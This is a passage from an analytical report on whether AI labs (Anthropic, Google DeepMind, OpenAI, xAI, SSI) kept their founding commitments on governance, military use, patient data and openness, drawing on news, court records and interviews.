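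The founders need the employees' support, which is a real check on them, especially at a company that many people joined for its stated mission. But employees also own stock and may be loyal to the people who run the company. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees might be able to defeat the LTBT in a formal vote.

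The founders' special voting power ends once there have been fewer than three of them at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly. The LTBT's share has no expiry date, so its influence should grow as the founders leave.

### Verdicts

Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause. Mentat claims it did so "quietly", but the company published the new policy with an explanation, and Kaplan discussed the change with a national magazine. Anthropic had always said it would revise the RSP, so it was entitled to change the text. But it withdrew the main assurance it had given to people worried about its models, and mostly offered information instead. Anthropic never announced a pause under the original rule, so the commitment was never clearly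 tested.

Anthropic kept its specific promise that disinterested trustees would be able to elect most of the board, but whether this amounts to independent control is untested. There is no public example of the LTBT's directors blocking something the founders wanted, and the founders may be able to overrule the LTBT with employees' help. A board decision to delay a profitable model over Dario Amodei's objection would be much stronger evidence of independence than anything in the S-1.

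## What became of the ethics conditions Google accepted when it bought DeepMind?

DeepMind's founders sought independent oversight when they sold the whole company to Google in January 2014. Google reportedly agreed that an ethics board would oversee DeepMind's technology and that nobody would use the technology for military purposes. Neither company has published the text of these conditions.

### The evidence for the two conditions

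Journalists knew about the ethics board almost immediately. In February 2014, Lin and Selinger asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on one. It is less certain that a contract gave the board control over any AGI, because that claim rests on a single unnamed source in 1843 magazine.

The evidence for the military condition comes mainly from Demis Hassabis. In a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, he said the terms of the acquisition ruled out military or intelligence use of any DeepMind technology. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, told him that he had signed a contract with this condition, Hassabis denied that he had compromised but did not dispute that the contract existed.

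A founder's statement a year after the sale is good evidence that there was a condition. But it doesn't show how long the condition was supposed to last, whether Google could end it, or what counted as DeepMind's technology once Google's engineers had built on it.

### What the ethics board did

The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google about the board. The only on-the-record answer it got was from Hassabis, who said at a press conference in January 2016, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." DeepMind would not say who was on it. In 2019 the magazine article *DeepMind and Google* cited an unnamed source who said all three founders were members. DeepMind refused to answer the magazine's detailed questions about the agreement.

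Accounts from inside the company suggest that the board did very little. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, has written that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and was then effectively abandoned. A former employee told Business Insider in 2021 that it had never met. These accounts conflict with each other and with Hassabis's answer, but none mentions a decision by the board.

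DeepMind later created other bodies with narrower roles. From 2016 an Independent Review Panel of outsiders examined its health work. In October 2017 DeepMind started an AI ethics research team, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser. Neither group had any authority over what Google did with DeepMind's technology.

### The attempt to gain a separate legal structure

The founders also tried to change DeepMind's legal position. According to Business Insider, DeepMind's leaders told staff in 2017 that it would become a "global interest company", a label with no legal meaning. Their later, more concrete plan was to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive license to its technology, provided that Alphabet kept the technology out of uses such as weapons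 and surveillance.

A separate DeepMind could have objected if Alphabet broke the terms of its license, although it would still have needed Alphabet's money.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. The founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and they had wanted a board that could keep AGI out of Google's hands. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

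Hassabis has since lost faith in such arrangements. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, he says that even a company with a governance board could not count on it in a crisis. He decided to earn the trust of Google's leaders instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 gives his view some support. But Hassabis reached this view after Google had refused him an independent structure, and being present for a decision is useful only if he can persuade the people who make it.

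### How Google's limits on military work changed

A staff revolt, not the DeepMind sale, led Google to set its first public limits on military AI. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract.

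That June, Google published its AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The following month, DeepMind, its three founders and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

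| Date | Limit | What it covered | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No military or intelligence use | Technology from DeepMind | Presumably the parties to the sale agreement |
| June 2018 | No weapons designed mainly to injure, and no surveillance that breaks international norms | All of Google's AI | Google |
| July 2018 | No support for lethal autonomous weapons | The people and organizations that signed | Each signer |
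| Feb. 2025 | Benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | All of Google's AI | Google |
| April 2026 | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | One Pentagon contract | Google and the Pentagon |

The 2018 list was looser than the 2014 condition because it allowed military work that did not involve weapons. Google used this freedom in December 2022, when it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract, according to The Next Web.

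In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and the combined unit builds the Gemini models that Google sells to businesses and governments. In 2014, the military condition applied to a small research lab with no products. If Google had honored it after the merger, it could not have sold its main AI models to any military.

### Why Hassabis changed his view

Google removed the list of excluded applications on February 4, 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" but did not mention weapons.

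In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said that large language models had become widely available and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He wanted Google to help where it was especially capable, such as defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although some countries were building them.

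The availability of other models is a poor argument for the work Google has since accepted, because the Pentagon would have had little reason to negotiate for Google's models if freely available ones could have met its needs. Hassabis's argument about threats to democracies is stronger, and many people would accept it as a reason to help with cyber defense. But it doesn't explain why Google also needed to drop its promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

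Hassabis told Perrigo that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text did include a test like this, but it also ruled out certain weapons and surveillance regardless of their benefits, and Google removed that part. Google now weighs the benefits and risks of each project itself, usually in private.

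### The 2026 agreement

Google's current military work grew out of a contract worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon's AI office announced in July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received similar contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) cites redacted documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, showing that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

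On April 27, 2026, Google amended its contract to let the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That same day, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

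The full contract is not public. The Information reported its main terms, citing a person familiar with the matter:

- The department may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control.
- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
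- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

An official confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named Google among eight companies whose AI the department would use on classified networks. Two months later, US Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had still not given Congress the contract language for any of the agreements.

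Experts Nolan cites say the second term does not oblige the department to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told her that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

Google defended the agreement as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Google was providing its commercial models on standard industry terms, and that its government work included logistics, cybersecurity and translation. Google also said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" works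 with the military.

Google had practical reasons to sign. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing them. But Google's commitment on weapons and surveillance has little force if the company cannot veto a use and may not know about it. The employees made this argument in their letter to Pichai and concluded that Google could avoid such uses only by rejecting all classified work.

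### Alex Turner's attempt to stop it

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the agreement and later published a long account of his efforts. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, because he thought the company needed to keep Dean. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines on weapons and surveillance.

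Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that some officials became warier of relying on Google because its employees had signed the brief.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could have offered the Pentagon as an alternative. It had two main restrictions:

- Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each engagement.
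- Nobody could use it to turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who were not already under investigation.

A seven-member panel would have reviewed defense contracts. Its advice would not have been binding, and it could have delayed a contract by at most ten days, but Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any times it had overruled the panel.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on April 1. Turner writes that Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it, and that they never gave him an assessment. Turner resigned after Google signed.

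Turner acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is speculation, and he does not know everything that Dean or Hassabis did privately. But the reported contract terms support his main complaint, that months of internal objections produced no binding limit on weapons or surveillance.

The Pentagon might well have rejected Turner's proposal. In January it had given its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, so Google may have had to accept those terms or go without a classified contract. Turner thought Google should have been willing to go without one.

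Google has turned down at least one military project this year. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, citing a lack of "resourcing". The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records reviewed by Bloomberg News. Such a review can stop a project whose purpose is obvious in advance, but it is much less useful under an agreement that lets the customer decide the purposes.

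Other employees left after Turner. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over Google's military work for the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids.

### The promise about patients' data

DeepMind made a separate promise about health data two years after the sale. In February 2016, it launched a health division under its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The division developed Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse, and needed sensitive hospital records for this work. That year, Suleyman wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

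By the end of 2017, DeepMind had agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The UK's data protection regulator found that one of these hospitals had broken the law in how it handled patient data. That was a separate issue from whether DeepMind shared the data with Google.

In November 2018, DeepMind announced that its health division would become part of the new Google Health. According to *DeepMind and Google*, DeepMind gave the partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind told the magazine that no contracts had moved to Google yet, and that none would move without the hospital's consent. It added that Streams becoming a Google service did not mean patient data "can be used to provide other Google products or services".

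The word "other" changes the promise, because in 2016 Suleyman had ruled out any link between patient data and a Google product, and Streams was about to become one. Streams completed its move to Google in September 2019, when several hospitals agreed to new contracts with the company. DeepMind's later assurance still gave patients some protection, because it ruled out using their records for products such as advertising. There is no public evidence that Google used them that way.

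The Independent Review Panel could not prevent the transfer. One member, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017 because he worried that the panel was mostly window-dressing, according to people familiar with his departure. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, disagreed, arguing that members were unusually free to speak publicly because they owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality. Both could be right, since members could criticize a decision but had no power to block it.

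### What was breached

| Promise | Verdict | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology (2014) | Dropped quietly | No known decisions, and at most one reported meeting |
| That board's control over AGI (2014) | Untested | Google has not announced that it has built AGI |
| No military use of DeepMind's technology (2014) | Dropped quietly | Google sells the technology to militaries, but the contract is secret |
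| No excluded weapons or surveillance (2018) | Dropped openly | Google was entitled to change its own policy |
| No support for lethal autonomous weapons (2018) | Untested | No public evidence that such a weapon uses Gemini |
| No link between patient data and Google products (2016) | Reinterpreted | Streams itself became a Google product |

Google broke the military condition, as Hassabis described it in 2015, well before the 2026 agreement. According to Perrigo, by April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Google never announced that the condition had ended, and Hassabis explained the change only after journalists asked him about it.

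Outsiders cannot tell whether Google also breached a contract. The agreement may have expired, or Google and DeepMind may have amended it. Hassabis, who negotiated the sale, has defended Google's military work and has not accused the company of breaking its word.

Whether Google changed its 2018 principles openly is a close call. Google published the new text and gave a reason for it, but did not point out that the ban on weapons was gone.

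The pledge on autonomous weapons could become the hardest for DeepMind's leaders to defend. Turner argues that the leaders already support such weapons by building AI for a military that wants them and has accepted no binding restriction. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, so the contract may not yet have contributed to an autonomous weapon. If the department uses Gemini in one, the people who signed the pledge may never find out.

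## Did labs keep their promises of openness?

Google and DeepMind never published their ethics conditions, but OpenAI published its promises about openness in its 2015 launch announcement. It said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that its patents, if any, "will be shared with the world". Only the statement about patents is a firm promise, because OpenAI could encourage publication and still withhold particular results. OpenAI was more definite about publishing in its 2016 application for tax exemption.

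At the time, Musk argued that the best defense against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*.

### What the founders meant by "open"

OpenAI's founders were already discussing the limits of openness three weeks after the launch. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had circulated a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on January 2, 2016, in an email reproduced by the archive Internal Tech Emails. The post was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves extremely fast once it reaches a certain level. Sutskever agreed that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person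 with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

Ilya Sutskever concluded in an email to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied, "Yup."

OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. In the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". VentureBeat printed the parenthesis.

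The email is good evidence against Musk's complaint that OpenAI misled him about openness, but it is less helpful to OpenAI's reputation with everyone else. Recruits and the public had read the launch announcement, which did not say that openness might be temporary or that it was partly a way to attract staff.

OpenAI made the warning public in April 2018, when it wrote in its Charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing, and that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important. Willison found that OpenAI also stopped saying in its tax return that year that it wanted to share its plans. Anyone who joined or funded OpenAI after the Charter came out had fair notice that it might publish less for safety reasons, but OpenAI did not give protection from competitors as a reason in the Charter.

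### Papers, weights and source code

A lab can be open in several ways, and people often use the same word for all of them:

- **Open papers** explain how the lab built a model and how well it performs. A rival with enough money and skill can use a detailed paper to build something similar.
- **Open weights** are the files of the trained model itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the lab can't take it back.
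- **Open source** requires more. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must also release the code and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Few models meet the last standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the required information about data. The standard can be met, though. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

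### What OpenAI released and what it withheld

| Model | What OpenAI released | What it withheld | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | A paper and the smallest version, then larger versions over nine months | The full model until November, and the training data | Misuse, such as fake news and spam |
| GPT-3 (2020) | A detailed paper and paid access | The weights | Income for research, the cost of running the model, and easier control of misuse |
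| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results, a safety report and paid access | The weights, model size, architecture, computing power, data and training method | Competition and safety |
| gpt-oss (2025) | The weights of two models under a permissive license | The training data and full training code | Wider access to AI |

GPT-2 is the best example of OpenAI limiting openness for safety. OpenAI had no commercial language model to protect, and its caution annoyed many of the researchers it wanted to impress. It released the larger versions in May, August and November 2019 while it looked for signs of misuse, and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave limited protection because the paper was public, and in August two graduate students from Brown University released their own replica of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train.

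OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. By June 2020, when it began to sell access to GPT-3, it had a for-profit arm to finance. The first reason it gave for not releasing the model's weights was income. It also argued that it could cut off abusive customers, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model. Three months later it gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3. Preventing misuse might justify licensing the model only to companies that OpenAI trusted, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI licensed it to only one.

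OpenAI did not disclose even the model's size in its March 2023 GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

The gpt-oss models of August 2025 were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) called them open source, but without the training data they don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Two days after releasing them, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. It has continued to sell access to its best models. Between September 22 and October 26, 2026, it announced several GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models as products and described none as open-weight.

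### Was the reason safety or competition?

Asking who could use the withheld information is one way to separate the two explanations. A spammer could have used GPT-2's weights immediately, so withholding them made sense as a precaution. GPT-4's parameter count and the amount of computing power used to train it are useful to a rival lab but not to a spammer.

OpenAI could answer that helping rivals is dangerous because it speeds up a race in which labs may neglect safety. This argument is consistent with the Charter, which warns about such a race. But it would justify keeping almost any trade secret, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI is using it sincerely.

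Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details of GPT-4, although he expected that to change as models became more dangerous. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the first place. His account is strong evidence because he co-wrote the 2015 announcement and had little reason to exaggerate the commercial motive.

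Competition later pushed OpenAI back toward openness. In January 2025, days after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI still postponed the release of its open-weight gpt-oss models that summer for more safety tests. Its researchers trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even these fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high risk.

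Withholding weights can improve safety, but mainly by gaining time. Mozilla estimates that open models match the abilities of closed ones after about four months. Defenders could use those months to fix software flaws that a new model can find, for example. The lab can also charge more during that time, while nobody else offers an equivalent model.

OpenAI openly dropped its original policy of publishing most of its research, and it listed in the GPT-4 report what it was leaving out. Its Charter had predicted that it would publish less because of safety concerns, but competition turned out to be at least as important a reason. OpenAI has also reinterpreted its promise that its patents would be "shared with the world." In 2024 it pledged to use them only defensively, though people lose this protection if they bring claims against OpenAI or harm it. This policy is better than suing competitors,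 but the original promise had no such conditions.

### xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. By May 9 of that year xAI had given up its own benefit status, according to state records CNBC reported on in August 2025. xAI had not announced the change, and CNBC reported that one of Musk's lawyers still described it as a public benefit corporation in a court filing a year later.

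The status had little force as a promise, but giving it up removed even the formal duty to consider the public. Verdict: dropped quietly.

xAI's record on openness is better. In March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI, it released the weights of Grok-1, its first large model, under a permissive license. Musk said in February 2025 that xAI's "general approach" was to open each version once the next was fully out, and that Grok 2 would follow within a few months. This describes a strategy and makes a forecast, which is weaker than a commitment. xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, after it had already launched Grok 4. The license barred people from using the model to train other models, a restriction that open-source licenses do not allow. Musk then promised Grok 3 in about six months. It is unclear whether xAI met that date.

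SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. That July, PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) described Grok 4.5 as SpaceX's model. Sina's *xAI开源核心构建工具Grok Build 推动AI开发领域技术共享* (2026) reports that the business is now called SpaceXAI. It also says that on July 15 the company published the source code of Grok Build, its AI tool for writing software, the first time it had opened a core engineering tool.

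Musk also pledged that month to open the entire codebase of X, his social network, after criticism of how Grok handled users' code (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*). Publishing a tool's code lets programmers check what the tool does with their files, but it does not let them run or study the model behind the tool.

Musk has reinterpreted his promise to open xAI's models. He calls the policy open source, but xAI released Grok 2's weights only after replacing the model, and under a restrictive license. Outsiders still get more access to Grok 2 than to GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released. Since the sale, the policy has depended on a larger company with many other interests, and Musk can change it by posting on X.

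### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI did not promise to publish its work. It committed at its founding to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. SSI says on its website that its business model keeps safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

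In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He still saw merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there was value in letting people see powerful AI at work. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do cannot compare with watching an AI do it.

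Another of Patel's arguments for early release was that engineers have made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer largely by finding and fixing failures in use. Sutskever answered that even a direct route to superintelligence would end in a gradual release. He also said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans.

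When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would "reveal itself". SSI has not described a way to earn revenue, so it relies on investors' patience to protect it from the market. Sutskever argued that SSI's money goes further than it seems, because rivals spend much of theirs on serving customers and developing product features.

Those investors have since become more important. On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and supplying its newest chips, which would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. The announcement still described SSI as having one goal and one product. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites reports that NVIDIA would invest $5 billion, on top of the $7 billion SSI had already raised. It adds that SSI had no revenue and did not intend to sell AI products soon.

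A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. One of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI intended to release its first language model within days. His forecast is weak evidence of what SSI had decided, and it conflicts with the July report, though the company's plans may have changed in between.

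SSI had not publicly released anything as of late August 2026, so its promise was untested. Its leaders have kept the original wording but have made clear that they may not follow it. Selling an ordinary language model before building superintelligence would break the promise as written. Sutskever could describe such a model as the first step of a gradual release, but that description would suit investors who want a product just as well.

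## When has a founding commitment constrained a lab?

A lab can keep a promise that never affected its behavior, because it may have wanted to do the same thing anyway. A commitment has constrained a lab only if a case meets all three parts of this test:

- **Cost.** The lab gave up money, time or influence that it could have had.
- **Different choice.** It would probably have acted otherwise without the commitment.
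- **Cause.** The commitment explains the choice better than a law, a scandal or a commercial motive does.

OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit in control in 2025 fails the third part, because two attorneys general had pressed for it. The second part is often the hardest to judge, because it requires guessing what the lab would have done without the commitment. The best evidence is usually what a similar lab without that commitment did when it faced the same choice.

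### Anthropic's refusal to lift two military restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, and by January 2026 they could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

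In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

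The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. He made the formal designation on March 3.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results:

- **California.** The district court blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law Hegseth had cited covers sabotage by an adversary. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.
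- **Washington, D.C.** A federal appeals court upheld the designation under a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one, on September 25. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force.

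#### Did the refusal cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic told the California court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A company seeking an urgent court order has reason to give high estimates of its losses, and the March order prevented some of them. The appeals court in Washington described the financial risk as "relatively contained". But Nolan reported that Anthropic was still warning investors in October of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended.

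The timing matters more than the exact amount. Hegseth made his threats before Anthropic refused, so the company knew it was risking a large loss.

The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted against Anthropic. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. In April, when the same judges declined to suspend the designation, they had called that refusal "the impetus" for it, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The California court thought the government was mainly punishing Anthropic for arguing in public. It noted that on March 4, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

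If the California court is right, Anthropic might have kept both restrictions and lost much less by staying quiet. The Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so Anthropic could still have lost the contract, but it might have kept its business with other government contractors.

#### Would Anthropic have signed without the restrictions?

Anthropic very probably would have signed without its commitment to the two restrictions. OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted "lawful use" terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic also gave way on most of its other restrictions, so it was willing to compromise with this customer on rules it cared less about.

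No law required Anthropic to refuse, and no scandal preceded the decision. Refusing put billions of dollars in revenue at risk, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic may have hoped that a reputation for principle would attract staff and customers, but that would have been a poor reason to take such a risk.

#### Were the restrictions founding commitments?

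The restrictions were terms in a usage policy for military customers, and the agencies did not start using Claude until about three years after Anthropic's founding. The company's 2021 certificate has no rule about weapons or surveillance.

Anthropic itself linked the restrictions to its founding, telling the court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That may be sincere, but Anthropic wrote it for a lawsuit, and a purpose as broad as Anthropic's could support many different rules.

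Amodei gave the Pentagon more practical reasons in his emails. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and he argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. The first reason might no longer apply once Anthropic builds a better model. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic had been willing to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called to ask for them. If so, at least one of the restrictions was less absolute than Anthropic had publicly suggested.

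The case therefore clearly meets the first two parts of the test. It meets the third with a qualification, because the rule that constrained Anthropic was a later policy, which its leaders saw as applying its founding purpose.

The refusal constrained Anthropic's contracts more than the Pentagon's actions. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or use technical means to enforce the restrictions, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

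### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They did not need consent from Microsoft or any other investor. For a few days, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, as OpenAI had promised it would.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the letter too. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

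The dismissal is good evidence that the nonprofit had real legal power. A board elected by investors would probably have consulted them before removing the leader of such a fast-growing company. The nonprofit's directors put an enormous amount of money at risk, so the dismissal meets the first two parts of the test, if only briefly.

It is less clear that OpenAI's mission explains why the directors dismissed Altman. They did not accuse him of breaking the Charter or of releasing a dangerous model. Testimony at the 2026 trial was mostly about trust. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman rebutted criticism of his leadership when he testified. Any board might dismiss a chief executive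 it did not trust, but these directors had a further reason because they ran a charity, and they could not protect its mission if they could not rely on what he told them.

Altman's return showed the limits of the board's power. The directors could remove him but couldn't make employees stay, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few people and much less influence over AI. Natasha McCauley, another of the four, told the court that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra. She resigned after Altman's return.

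### The delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee

In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, would not say whether the committee had ever used its power to halt a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, also reported that Kolter thought the agreements with the two attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

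Kolter gave more detail under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he described many occasions, besides the two formal requests for a delay, when the committee held up a release by asking for information or data before its final review.

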